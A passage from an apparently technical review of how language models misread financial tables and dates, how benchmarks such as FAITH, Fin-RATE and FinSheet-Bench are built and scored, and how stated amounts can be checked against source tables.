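The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Gemini's score fell from 79.6% on single values to 70.7% on tables, but a table counts as correct only if all its values are right. If errors were independent, a table score of 70.7% would imply that about 95.6% of the individual values were right, given an average of 7.75 values per table (0.956^7.75 ≈ 0.71). A model that got each value right only 79.6% of the time would get just 17% of the tables right.

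Errors in a table are not independent, because one misread total can make several cells wrong. Even so, Gemini's accuracy per value would be below 79.6% only if fewer than about 30% of the values in its wrong tables were right. Gemini also scored higher on tables than on single values when the question combined periods, with 90.6% against 74.7% in one category and 76.5% against 59.3% in another. Those two categories contain only 32 and 17 tables, and the tables may ask for easier indicators, but these results are no evidence that tables make period errors more likely.

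The paper also includes a pair of cases about growth in net assets. Gemini gave the correct figure of 6.19% for one company when asked for that figure alone. When it had to fill in a table for another company, it answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%. It compared the company's latest net assets, 1,311.76 million yuan, with the 1,355.79 million at the start of the year instead of the balance on the same date a year earlier (about 1,370 million, judging by the correct percentage). This is the comparison-column error described above. The paper attributes the error to the table format, but because the two cases concern different companies, they don't show that Gemini would have answered correctly if asked about the second company alone.

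A model gave 202.25% for one company's growth in gross profit in the third quarter of 2022, where the answer key has 58.49%. The model probably gave the value for the wrong row, because 202.25% is exactly the key's figure for growth in operating profit in the same quarter. In another probable misdiagnosis, the paper attributes the error to a failure to convert the earlier year's figure to a single quarter.

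#### How far to trust the scores

The published scoring rule checks only that each correct value appears somewhere in the model's output. A table with the 2024 and 2025 columns swapped would therefore get full marks, even though every value would be under the wrong year. If the software follows the published rule, the scores on tables are somewhat too high.

A larger doubt concerns the answer key. On questions from the training set, which the experts did not audit, Gemini scored only 34.5% on tables and 66.3% on single values, even with formulas. The training set has almost the same mix of question types as the test set. The audit also removed too few questions to explain the difference. Even if all 44 removed questions had been tables that Gemini got wrong, including them would have lowered its score only to 55%.

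The most likely explanation is that the unaudited key contains wrong answers. If Gemini is equally good at both sets, errors in about 9% of the key's values would explain the gap on tables, and errors in about 17% would explain the gap on single values. These are rough estimates, because the paper does not report how many answers the experts changed. One of the paper's worked examples has the same problem. Its three trailing-twelve-month expenses add up to 3,918.49 (in units of 10,000 yuan), but the stated answer is 3,606.24, a difference the paper attributes to unspecified adjustments. The audited scores are therefore the better ones to use, though they may still count some correct answers as wrong.

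For some questions, a report needed for the calculation was deliberately removed. One question asks for growth in operating cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2023, but the nine-month reports are missing. The correct response is that the information is insufficient. A model that instead compares the two annual figures, 105.9 million and 4.6 million yuan, will report growth of about 2,200%. The paper gives no separate score for these questions, so it does not show how often models decline to answer when they should.

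### Following a company across several years

*Fin-RATE*, from February 2026, tests a looser kind of work with periods. It has 2,500 questions about single passages, 2,500 that compare companies and 2,500 that follow one company over several years, all based on the filings of 43 companies between 2020 and 2025. Given the right passages, 17 models answered an average of 28.8% of the single-passage questions fully correctly, but only 14.4% of the questions about several years and 10.1% of those comparing companies. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two results.)

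GPT-5 with web search, the strongest general model, did not show this drop. It scored 43.0% on single passages and 43.5% across years, far below the human experts' 92.4% and 85.9%. Smaller models and models fine-tuned for finance account for much of the average drop. Fin-R1, a model fine-tuned for finance, fell from 57.5% to 9.7%.

Three language models sorted the errors into types. On questions about several years, 5.03% of the errors were time mismatches (a wrong year or quarter). Misunderstanding what the question asked for was far more common, at 35.38%, as when a model summarised each year but left out the trend. Time mismatches matter more than their frequency suggests because they can reverse a conclusion. In one case, the relevant share of a company's revenue was 70% in 2022 and 65% in 2023. The model found both numbers but swapped the years, so its answer showed a rise instead of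 a fall.

Some period errors begin before the model receives any text, when the software that searches a large collection of filings picks a passage from the wrong year. This software can search for matching words or for similar meaning. In *Fin-RATE*'s questions about several years, a word-matching method found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a method based on meaning. A company's annual reports repeat much of their wording, so a passage from the wrong year can be very similar to the right one. A model that receives only the 2022 passage may present the 2022 figures as those for 2023.

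### How dates reach the model

Models read dates, like amounts, as tokens, and these often don't line up with the day, month and year. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606. Llama 3 splits it into 102, 716 and 06, so the first token contains the month and the first digit of the day.

The fragmentation of a date can be scored by comparing its tokens with its day, month and year. The score is 0 when they match exactly. It rises by 0.10 if a token boundary breaks up one of these parts, by 0.10 if the separators are lost, by 0.05 for each extra token, and by up to 0.30 depending on how much the whole set of tokens differs from the ideal one. In a test of six models on dates from four periods, the correlation between this score and accuracy was −0.61, meaning that models tended to do worse where dates were more fragmented.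 Across six date formats, the correlation was −0.42. For example, GPT-4o-mini got 71.2% right with dates such as 14/03/2025 but 61.2% when the slashes were missing.

These correlations do not show that the splitting causes the errors. The six models differ in size and training as well as in how they split dates. Old and future dates are also rarer in training text, which could lower accuracy however a tokenizer splits them. Even the comparison of formats is imperfect, because removing the slashes also makes a date harder to interpret. For example, 03122025 could be 3 December or 12 March.

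*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a later study with three of the same authors, suggests that splitting dates into fragments matters little in English. The study translated 750 questions into four other languages and wrote the dates in several formats, for a total of 15,000 questions. For date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was only −0.17 in English, compared with −0.89 in Arabic and −0.97 in Hausa, which has far less training text than English. An analysis of 285,000 answers to all types of question showed the same pattern, with almost no effect of fragmentation in English, German and Chinese taken together.

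In those three languages, accuracy depended more on how the model represents time internally, and models did better when a linear formula could recover the year from their internal states. One explanation is that models see so many English dates in training that they learn to put the pieces of a date back together. The 2025 paper has some evidence for this. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the fourth layer contained enough information to tell whether two differently written dates before 2010 were the same, whereas a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 12 layers. For dates since 2010 the pattern was less clear, and the 7-billion model needed 17 layers.

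The 2026 results are also correlations, and some of the scores are odd. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters got only 19% of the English questions right, while the version with 4 billion got 54.7%, so answer format may explain part of the difference between models. The models also had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered their scores compared with normal use. For accounts in English, token splitting is at most a minor cause of wrong dates. It is a more likely cause when a table is in a language with little training text or uses another calendar.

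Some date errors come from ambiguous date formats, not from tokens. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao's test includes the question of which date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. It accepts 18 November 1997, which is correct if 5/4 means 5 April, and 17 December 1997, which is correct if it means 4 May. A bank export with dates in this form is just as ambiguous, and a model that chooses the wrong reading will misplace payments by weeks or months.

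### Wrong durations and wrong order

A model can also read both dates correctly and still get the calculation wrong. The 2025 tests covered ten models that had up to 14 billion parameters or were of undisclosed size. They were right 88% to 97% of the time when judging whether two differently written dates were the same, but scored between 24% and 65% when adding or subtracting days, weeks and months. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.7% on the first task and 56.7% on the second. A guess is more likely to be right on the first task, but the gap suggests that models have more trouble calculating with dates than reading them. Date arithmetic has more special cases than ordinary subtraction because months differ in length and some years have an extra day. As with sums, a model can avoid this difficulty by running code, if it passes the right dates to the program.

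A duration also depends on what one counts. The activity in the example account runs from 2 to 9 March, which is eight days if both the first and last days are counted and seven if only one is. The first wire left on 5 March at 15:30 and the last deposit arrived on 9 March at 10:05. The dates are four days apart, but the clock times are 3 days, 18 hours and 35 minutes apart. In most of the United States, the elapsed time was an hour shorter because the clocks went forward on 8 March. A model that answers "four days" has rounded, which may be harmless in a summary but not when a rule sets a limit in hours.

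The example summary also wrongly places the first wire before the third deposit. Both happened on 5 March, the deposit at 11:02 and the wire at 15:30, so a model cannot determine their order from the date column alone. If the software that prepares the table drops the times, or sorts same-day payments by amount, the model may guess the order from their position in the list.

It is harder to say how often models make such errors when they are given both times. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues included questions about whether an event came before or after a given date, but the accuracy they report for each language averages these with questions on date arithmetic and time zones. GPT-4o's average in English was 54.3%. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tests the ordering of facts that a model already knows. This differs from comparing two rows of a table because a model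 can fail by misremembering a date.

### Knowledge from after the cut-off date

Users often want an answer based only on information available by a certain date. For instance, an analyst might ask what a company's 2022 accounts implied about the following year, without wanting the model to use the 2023 results. If those results were in the model's training data, it may use them anyway. Researchers call this temporal leakage or look-ahead bias. The leaked figure can be true even though the supplied table does not support it.

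*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them now old. One test asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies a year after a stated "today". The researchers first asked for each price without a cut-off and kept only those the model remembered. They counted a prediction within 3% of the true price as a leak.

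When asked a plain question, GPT-4o and Claude leaked later information about 87% of the time, and Gemini 36%. An explicit instruction not to use later information lowered these rates to 7% for GPT-4o, 44% for Claude and 6% for Gemini. However, the average gap between GPT-4o's predictions and those of human analysts grew from 72 to 491, so it seems to have avoided the true prices partly by giving unrealistic ones.

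In another test, models were asked for the exact date of an event that, according to the prompt, had not yet happened. Leakage of later information was worst when the event was close to the cut-off. GPT-4o gave the true date 67% of the time when the event was a week away and 12% when it was a year away. An instruction to ignore later information lowered GPT-4o's one-week rate to 38%, but Gemini's rate stayed at about 97%. Asking the models to check their own answers for later information worked better, reducing Gemini's rate to 20% and Claude's from 60% to 3%.

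This test may exaggerate the problem. Its questions describe the event in the past tense, so the model can infer that it has happened. One sample question sets "today" at 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. The true date, 13 January 2012, is a legitimate answer because it falls before "today".

Other research has found less leakage in a task closer to investment practice. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) trained models only on text from before a given date, used them to predict share returns from financial news, and concludes that look-ahead bias in this task is modest. The two findings are compatible because a famous company's share price is much easier to memorize than how a share moved after one particular news story. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that follow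 instructions, including one trained on no text written after 1999. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one of similar size estimates how much the ordinary one gains from hindsight.

None of these tests supplied a financial table. A table probably reduces leakage, since the model can copy the figure it needs, but the risk remains when a question requires data the table doesn't contain. Companies also sometimes restate earlier results, so a model given the original report may answer with the revised 2022 revenue from memory. Checking that figure against the latest accounts won't reveal the error, because the two match.

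### Thresholds

The example summary describes each cash deposit as above the $10,000 reporting threshold, although the largest was $9,900. A model can make this error for several reasons, which require different corrections.

The model may use the wrong limit. Unless the prompt includes the rule, the model has to recall it, and may confuse the limit with one of the lower ones for suspicious activity reports, which all four deposits exceed. Limits also change. If Congress raises the limit, a model trained before the change will still recall the old figure, while a model trained afterwards may apply the new one to deposits made in March 2026. Applying the new figure to those deposits would be a form of leakage, and the results from *ExAnte* suggest that stating the date of the deposits might not prevent it. Putting the rule in the prompt, with the dates it applied, removes the need to recall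 it.

Alternatively, the model may have the right limit and the right amounts but reverse the comparison. A reversed conclusion can also come from wrong numbers that the model compared correctly. In one *Fin-RATE* case, a model had to say how a company's current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) had changed from one year to the next. It failed to find the amounts in the balance sheet and invented two ratios, which happened to change in the opposite direction from the true ones. Changing "higher" to "lower" in its answer would have left both ratios wrong.

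*Fin-RATE* also counts comparisons that the evidence does not support. Together, the 17 models made 4,834 more of these when answering questions about several companies than when answering questions about single passages, partly because the multi-company questions always ask for a comparison. The count covers statements about strategy and risk as well as numbers, so it only roughly indicates how often models misjudge a threshold.

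A third possibility is that the model compared the limit with a total for the wrong period. The four deposits fall on four different business days, so no daily total exceeds $9,900, but over the whole period they come to $38,900. A model that applied the daily limit to that total would report the limit as exceeded. The summary makes the same kind of mistake when it says that $38,500 was wired out within 24 hours of the last deposit. That is the correct total for both wires, but only the second, for $20,500, left after that deposit.

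A model that reports 540 as second-quarter revenue has also added up a flow over the wrong window. The FinIndices questions that combine several periods give some idea of how often models do this. When given the formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro got between a quarter and two-fifths of the single-value questions of this type wrong, though not always because of the period. Bank alerts differ because each rule defines its own window, such as a business day or a rolling 30 days. Torres and colleagues count misremembered limits, reversed comparisons and wrong windows together, so their error rates for money-laundering alerts don't show how common each one is.

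## Building and scoring a test from real tables

A bank or fund manager has to test a model on its own tables to learn how often the model misreads them. Most of the work is writing hundreds of questions and finding the right answers. For the FAITH test, Zhang and colleagues hid numbers in annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables. This avoids much of the work because the companies have already written both the sentences and the answers.

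### Hiding a number in an annual report

Zhang and colleagues used reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. They took ten random sentences from the chapter of each report where management discusses the year's results. Software found the numbers in these sentences, together with currency signs and words such as "million", and replaced one number at a time with a blank. The model received the incomplete sentence, the sentences before and after it, and the chapter's tables. A typical item came with 19 tables and about 12,800 characters of material.

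In the earlier imaginary income statement example, "Revenue rose to $150 million in 2025" would become "Revenue rose to ____ in 2025". The item is fair only if it meets three conditions.

The answer must be unique. "Revenue increased by ____" fails because $30 million and 25% are both right, so FAITH's prompt includes a hint about the kind of value expected. The hidden number must also be consistent with the tables. Otherwise, a model would lose a point for not repeating the company's mistake. Zhang and colleagues rely on the care that companies take over regulatory filings, but internal memos may be less reliable. Finally, the item must be answerable from the material supplied, either by finding the number or by calculating it. A sentence about how many shops a company opened fails if the tables contain no data on shop numbers.

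### Letting three models choose the items

Zhang and colleagues had at least two financial experts label each of 1,124 numbers from the prose of nine companies' reports, with a senior reviewer to settle disagreements. The experts judged only 300 answerable.

Labelling hundreds of reports this way would be slow, so the researchers gave the same task to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a model taking the test, these three could see the number, and they judged whether the tables supported it. The table compares their verdicts with the experts'.

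| Models that judged the number answerable | Experts: answerable | Experts: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 276 | 11 |
| Two | 12 | 23 |
| One | 11 | 164 |
| None | 1 | 626 |

The main set of FAITH contains 2,406 numbers from 453 companies, and all three models judged every number answerable. Requiring three models to agree is a good filter, but 11 of the 287 numbers they approved (3.8%, top row) had no answer in the tables. At that rate, about 92 items in the main set would have no answer. Claude Sonnet 4, the highest scorer, missed about 106 items, so faulty items could account for a large part of its apparent errors.

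The filter also discards 24 of the 300 answerable numbers. These are probably harder than average, because at least one strong model could not identify where the number came from even when given the number.

### The results of 2025

FAITH sorts its items into four levels. The lowest level requires looking up a single cell. The second requires a calculation on one quantity across periods or categories, such as revenue growth, and the third requires a calculation with two quantities, such as profit as a share of revenue. The highest level requires three or more quantities or several steps.

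The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 16 models. "Amount" includes the scale, so an answer of $150 is a wrong amount if the correct figure is $150 million. "Unit" covers only signs such as $ or %.

| Model | Main set | Amount | Unit | Expert-labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 98.7 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 97.8 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
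| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 85.5 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 56.0 |

Claude has the best overall score on the main set, but Gemini got more amounts right. Gemini lost about six points on answers that had the right amount but a missing or wrong unit. Gemini would therefore be the better choice for filling a column already headed "US dollars".

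If Zhang and colleagues had accepted answers with scale errors, Llama 3.3 70B would have scored 57.7% instead of 37.0%, so these errors make up about a third of its failures. Its low score may partly reflect how it wrote its answers. On the expert-labelled set, it got 95.3% of units right and easily beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On the main set, it got only 42.5% of units right and scored below the smaller model. Its ability to identify units is unlikely to differ that much between two sets of reports, so a change in answer format seems more plausible, though a reader who sees "$150" is misled in either case.

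The three models that filtered the items also took the test, which might have favoured them. The advantage seems to have been small, because they scored about as well on the 300 items in the last column, which the experts chose without the models' help.

#### Problems with the levels

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. Results on the expert-labelled set support this conclusion, since all 16 models did worse on calculations with two quantities than on lookups. On the main set, however, eight of the 16 did better on the calculations. One likely reason is that such calculations often produce a percentage, so the model can't make the mistake of leaving out "million".

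The two sets also got their levels differently. For the main set, each tested model classified its own reasoning, and an item received the most common label among the models that answered it correctly. Twenty items have no level, presumably because no model answered them correctly. The scores for each level therefore omit what may be the hardest items.

Only ten items in the main set are at the highest level. Gemini got nine right and Claude eight. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and nearly 100%, so these results are weak evidence of how well either model handles complicated calculations.

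Claude's published score of 82.6% for calculations on one quantity is also probably wrong. With that score, its results on the four levels imply an overall score of about 92%. But 95.8% of its amounts and 98.7% of its units were correct, so at least 94.5% of its answers must have had both right. A score of about 95.6% on those calculations would make the figures consistent.

### Mohawk Commons, step by step

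One FAITH item comes from Acadia Realty Trust, a company that owns shopping centres. According to its *2023 Annual Report*, one of its investment funds, Fund V, paid $20.2 million in January 2023 for a 90% interest in a venture, which bought the Mohawk Commons shopping centre for $62.1 million. The item hides the $20.2 million figure.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both calculated 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. This calculation omits the mortgage, which paid for most of the property. Fund V only had to contribute 90% of the remainder.

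A table in the same chapter gives Acadia's own share of the mortgage, $7.2 million, and its own share of the property, 18.1%. (Acadia's share is much smaller than 90% because other investors own most of Fund V.) In millions of dollars, the calculation from the table is

- whole mortgage: 7.2 ÷ 0.181 = 39.78
- remainder paid by the owners: 62.1 − 39.78 = 22.32
- Fund V's part: 22.32 × 0.9 = 20.09

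The table therefore gives $20.1 million, slightly less than the reported figure. Zhang and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model to answer correctly, did this division and obtained a mortgage of $39.7 million. But the division gives 39.78, which rounds to 39.8. The next sentence of the annual report, which FAITH's prompt includes, states that the mortgage was $39.7 million. With that figure, the remainder is $22.4 million and Fund V's part is $20.16 million, which rounds to $20.2 million. Acadia Realty Trust's accounts for the first quarter of 2023 support this result, listing the investment at $20.158 million.

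So Gemini probably took the mortgage from the prose, even if its written reasoning referred to the table. It still had to account for debt reducing what the buyer pays, which the other two models failed to do. But the case is weak evidence that Gemini can reconstruct a hidden quantity from a table. It also shows a flaw in the scoring, because FAITH would mark $20.1 million wrong even though it is the correct result of the table calculation.

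### A matching rule that accepts wrong amounts

FAITH's scoring program first converts words into digits, so that $1,230 million and $1.23 billion become the same number. It then infers each number's precision from its last non-zero digit, rounds both to the coarser precision and accepts the answer if they are equal. Zhang and colleagues designed the rule so that a model would not lose points for rounding differently from the company.

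Suppose the hidden number is $100 million and the model answers $120 million. The last non-zero digit of 100,000,000 is in the hundred-millions place, so the rule treats that number as precise only to the nearest hundred million. By the same rule, 120,000,000 is precise to the nearest ten million. The program rounds the answer to the coarser precision, which gives $100 million, and accepts it even though it is 20% too high. It would accept any answer from just over $50 million to just under $150 million.

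The scoring can also favor vague answers. If the hidden number is $149 million, "$100 million" counts as correct, so a model could improve its score by rounding everything heavily.

The paper's pseudocode calculates the coarser precision but then rounds with a different variable, whose name suggests the finer one. Rounding to the finer precision would reject $120 million. However, the paper's prose and the project page by Zhang and colleagues both describe rounding to the coarser precision. How much that inflates the published scores depends on how many of the hidden numbers and answers are round.

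A stricter rule needs an answer key whose values are found in or calculated from the table cells, because the company may have rounded the numbers in its prose. The question should state the unit and the number of decimal places, for example "in millions of dollars, to one decimal place". A copied figure must then match the key to that decimal place.

The scorer should accept a range of answers for calculated figures, because the inputs are rounded. The $7.2 million in the Mohawk table could be anything from 7.15 to 7.25, and the 18.1% could be 18.05% to 18.15%. With the purchase price between 62.05 and 62.15, a correct calculation can give any result from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million. If the range is too wide to distinguish a right method from a wrong one, it is better to leave the item out.

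| Correct answer | Model's answer | FAITH's rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.23 billion | $1,230 million | Accepts | Accepts |
| $100 million | $120 million | Accepts | Rejects |
| $149 million | $100 million | Accepts | Rejects |
| $20.2 million, calculated from rounded figures | $20.1 million | Rejects | Accepts |

### FinSheet-Bench and messier spreadsheets

Many working spreadsheets are messier than annual reports. Private equity funds, which buy and later sell whole companies, send investors workbooks with headings spread over several rows, blank lines, and fund names that sometimes appear in a column and sometimes in a row of their own. These files are confidential, so outsiders cannot test models on them. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the layout of eight real workbooks but replaces their contents.

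They invented new companies, people and dates. For each row, they multiplied the amounts from the time of purchase by one random factor between 0.5 and 2, and those from the time of sale by another, then changed each amount by up to another 5%. They also made two variants of each of the eight files, with about a third fewer rows and a different layout, bringing the total to 24 files. In one variant, they misspelled "Fund II" as "Fdund II". An institution could use the same method to share a test with an outside supplier.

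Changing each amount separately breaks relationships such as net debt = total debt − cash, which is a problem for consistency checks. Ravnik and colleagues recalculated values where the original followed an exact equation, but left approximate relationships broken. Multiplying every money amount in a file by the same factor is simpler and keeps all sums and differences consistent, but it disguises the data less well because every ratio between them stays the same.

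Ravnik and colleagues gave ten model configurations about 500 questions each. They supplied the whole workbook as comma-separated text and gave no special instructions. The newest models were from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.4%, GPT-5.2 with reasoning 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking 80.2%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% and Claude 66.7%. The next table shows where errors occurred.

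| Task | Top three models | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| Listing the companies in a fund | 93.3% | 85.5% |
| Finding funds that still hold investments | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Sorting companies by earnings | 79.2% | 37.5% |
| Totals, averages and maximums | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Counting companies or investments per fund | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Median ratio of net debt to earnings | 33.3% | 19.6% |

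Counting was harder than adding or averaging for the top three models, perhaps because a model has to find where each fund begins and ends before it can count. File size also affected accuracy. On the largest file, with 152 companies in eight funds, GPT-5.2 and Claude both fell to 55%, while Gemini scored 82%. That file has only 22 questions, so each one is worth about 4.5 percentage points.

Ravnik and colleagues argue that a model should extract the values and ordinary software should do the calculations. Their results partly support this, since four of the five best models correctly answered every question about a company's purchase value. They did not test such a system, which would still depend on the model finding the right funds and columns.

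The scoring is too lenient for an audit of financial figures. A program accepted numbers within 5% of the right answer, so if it treated counts like other numbers, it would accept 21 companies where there are 22. For answers with one value per fund, the looser of its two passes required only three-quarters of the values to be right, or six of eight. It also ignored the order of lists, including those that the model had to sort. Two language models judged the answers that the program could not settle, about half of the total. They agreed on 93.1% of these, and people reviewed the rest. The judges could agree and still be wrong, and it is unclear whether they checked the order of the sorted lists.

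### Choices for one's own test

Private documents have one advantage over published reports: a model cannot have memorised them in training. Otherwise, an in-house test has the same problems as FAITH and FinSheet-Bench, and most are easy to avoid.

#### Choosing and auditing the items

Every item in FAITH is meant to have an answer, so the test cannot measure whether a model would admit that a figure is missing. A test could easily fix this by including a few hundred of the discarded numbers that all three filtering models judged unanswerable, and counting "not in the table" as the correct response. When all three made that judgment, they were right 626 times out of 627, a better record than when they judged a number answerable. Numbers that the neighbouring sentences give away would have to be removed first. FinIndices used another method, which was to remove a report that the calculation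 needs. These items should have a separate score from the answerable ones, because a model that always declines would get all of them right.

The filter should use models that are not being tested. People can then review the items on which those models disagree and keep the good ones. In the expert-labelled sample, models disagreed on 210 of the 1,124 numbers, and only 23 of those were answerable. The review therefore takes some effort for a modest number of items, but it recovers difficult cases that a filter that requires unanimous agreement leaves out.

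Running every item once with the tables removed is also worthwhile, because an item that models can answer that way does not test whether they can read tables. FAITH, for example, hides one number at a time, so in "revenue rose 25%, from $120 million to $150 million" a model can work out any of the three numbers from the other two.

A person should audit the answer key, because the FinIndices results suggested that an unaudited key can contain many wrong answers even when a program calculated them. The auditor should check a model's answers that were marked wrong, to find items that penalise it unfairly, and a random sample of those marked correct, to find errors that a loose matching rule let through.

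#### Scoring value, unit and period

A single percentage doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, as the comparison of Claude and Gemini shows. Testers can prompt the model to fill in separate fields for the number, the scale, the currency or other unit, the period, and the cell it used, and a program can then score each field. Suppose revenue was 120 million US dollars in 2024 and 150 million in 2025. If a model gives "120, million, US dollars, 2025", the scale and currency are right, but the number belongs to 2024. The cell reference may show whether the model read the wrong column or wrote the wrong year.

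FAITH does not score the period separately. It also cannot detect a profit reported as a loss, because its prompt includes the hint that the missing value is positive. An in-house test should leave out that hint and score the sign together with the number. For overall accuracy, it should count an answer as correct only if every field is right.

#### How many items are enough

The number of items a test needs depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose a bank would accept a system that makes errors in 1% of its answers but not one that makes errors in 3%. If the system answers 99 items without an error, the bank can rule out an error rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence, because a system with a 3% error rate would have only a 4.9% chance of doing so well (0.97^99 ≈ 0.049). But a system with a true error rate of 1% would usually fail this test too, because its chance of answering all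 99 items correctly is only 37%.

A larger test can allow a few errors. With 303 items and a limit of four errors, a system with a 3% error rate has just under a 5% chance of passing, and one with a 1% error rate has an 81% chance. These probabilities come from the binomial distribution. A bank that wants this assurance at every difficulty level needs about 300 items per level, while FAITH has ten at its highest level.

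Comparing two systems takes more items. If the systems answer different items, each must answer about 770 to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both systems the same items usually reduces this number, because the systems tend to fail on the same difficult items.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but a confusing table can cause several at once. FAITH's 2,406 items come from only 1,122 sentences, with an average of about five items per company. A standard correction multiplies the required number of items by

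1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With five items per document and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the 303 items become about 545. Using one item from each of 303 documents avoids the correction.

A larger sample cannot make up for a faulty answer key. If 3.8% of the items have no answer, as experts found when they checked FAITH's filter, a perfect system could appear to fail the 3% limit. At error rates this low, someone has to check every item by hand before the test, which is feasible for 303 items.

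## Checking each stated amount against the table

FAITH and FinSheet-Bench come with answer keys, but a new question about a set of accounts has none, so a checker has to work from the table. This takes five steps: split the answer into claims, match each claim to table cells, repeat any calculation in code, compare the results, and give a verdict. A program can calculate and compare reliably. Choosing the cells and the formula requires interpreting both the answer and the table, and a mistake there is the easiest way for a wrong amount to pass the check.

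### Splitting the answer into claims

Each claim should contain one amount or count, along with the company or account, the item, the period and any condition that applies to it. "Revenue rose 25% to $150 million in 2025" becomes two claims, that revenue in 2025 was $150 million and that it was 25% higher than in 2024. The sentence does not mention 2024, so whoever splits it has to supply the comparison year. If the next sentence is "Profit was $12 million", the year 2025 has to be added to that claim as well.

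Software usually uses a language model to split the answer into claims, and the model can miss a claim or separate an amount from its condition. A simple program can catch missed amounts by listing every number in the answer and checking that each one appears in a claim. Quantities written as words, such as "five deposits" or "doubled", need their own search patterns.

### Binding an amount to its cells

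Binding a claim means identifying the table cells that determine whether it is true. The checker should use the item and the period to find the cell where their row and column meet, then read the value. Searching the table for the stated amount does not work, because a figure taken from the wrong cell will always match that cell, as in Nandula's test.

The binding should record the row, column, unit, scale and period. A balance sheet can have several rows called "Other", so the row needs its full path, such as Assets > Current assets > Other. The words "in millions" above a table do not apply to a row of earnings per share. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, a system whose table-reading code handles both cases. VeNRA also labels facts taken from prose as actual values, limits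 or formulas. Otherwise, a loan condition's 3.50 cap on the leverage ratio could be mistaken for the company's actual ratio.

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) has the model attach an identifier to each number as it writes. The identifier points to a record of the figure's indicator, country or other entity, time, value and unit, and every available figure has such a record. The program that displays the answer marks the number as verified if it agrees with the record. A number without an identifier gets no mark, even if it is right. The model cannot fake the mark by typing a tick, because the display program works out the status itself.

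However, this comparison covers only the number. One of Solatorio's records gives GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7%. If a model wrote "growth in 2023 was 5.7%" and attached the 2024 record, the number would match and receive the mark. A complete check must also compare the item, entity and period in the sentence with those in the record.

### Repeating the calculation

Code that checks a percentage should take its inputs from the table, not from the answer. Suppose an answer says that revenue rose 33%, from $120 million to $160 million, but the table gives the second amount as $150 million. A check that reuses the answer's amounts would pass the 33% because it is consistent with them. Recalculating from the table gives 25%.

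The formula has to come from outside the answer too. A checker that copies the formula from the model's working will repeat any mistake in it, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue. Better sources are a definition in the question, the company's own definition, or a list of formulas agreed in advance. For totals and counts, the code should also return the rows it used so a person can inspect them.

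### How much difference rounding can explain

If an answer copies a figure, the checker should round the cell to the precision shown in the answer and require an exact match. If the cell is $1,234 million, the checker should accept $1.2 billion and reject $1.3 billion. Solatorio's formula for rounded figures, like FAITH's matching rule, is too lenient because it rounds both the answer's figure and the table's. If it allows rounding to whole percentages, it accepts 6.4% for a true 5.7% because both round to 6%. Solatorio's formula for scale words is also too lenient. It accepts a number if multiplying it by an allowed factor gives the recorded value, even if the answer omits a word such as "million". If millions are an allowed factor, the formula as written accepts $150 for $150 million.

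Sums need a tolerance when the table prints its own total, because rounded figures often do not add up exactly. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022), a specification for checking sums in XBRL filings, treats each rounded figure as a range. An amount of 5,000, rounded to the nearest thousand, stands for anything from 4,500 to 5,500. In general, a figure rounded to a unit u can differ from the exact amount by up to u/2. If a table adds n such figures, their errors can add up to n × u/2. The company rounds the total separately, which can add another u/2, so

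largest difference = n × u/2 + u/2 = (n + 1) × u/2

For example, three items of $1.4 million each appear as 1, 1 and 1 in a table in millions, while their total of $4.2 million appears as 4. The sum of the rounded items differs from the stated total by 1, and the formula allows up to 2. The difference can reach 2 if a company rounds halves to the nearest even number. Three items of $0.5 million then appear as 0, 0 and 0, and their total of $1.5 million appears as 2.

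This limit is a worst case, and the difference in a long column will rarely come close to it. If rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the typical difference (one standard deviation) is √((n + 1)/12) × u. For 20 items, that is about 1.3 units, compared with a limit of 10.5. Rounding could therefore produce a difference of 9 units, but a missing small item is a far more likely explanation. A checker could accept differences of up to about three standard deviations (4 units here) and send anything between 4 and 10.5 to a person.

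Some companies truncate amounts by dropping the extra digits, so both 3.4 and 3.7 become 3. The printed total of n positive items is then never below the sum of the printed items, and can exceed it by up to (n − 1) × u. For example, three items of 3.7 are each printed as 3 and add up to 9, while their total of 11.1 is printed as 11.

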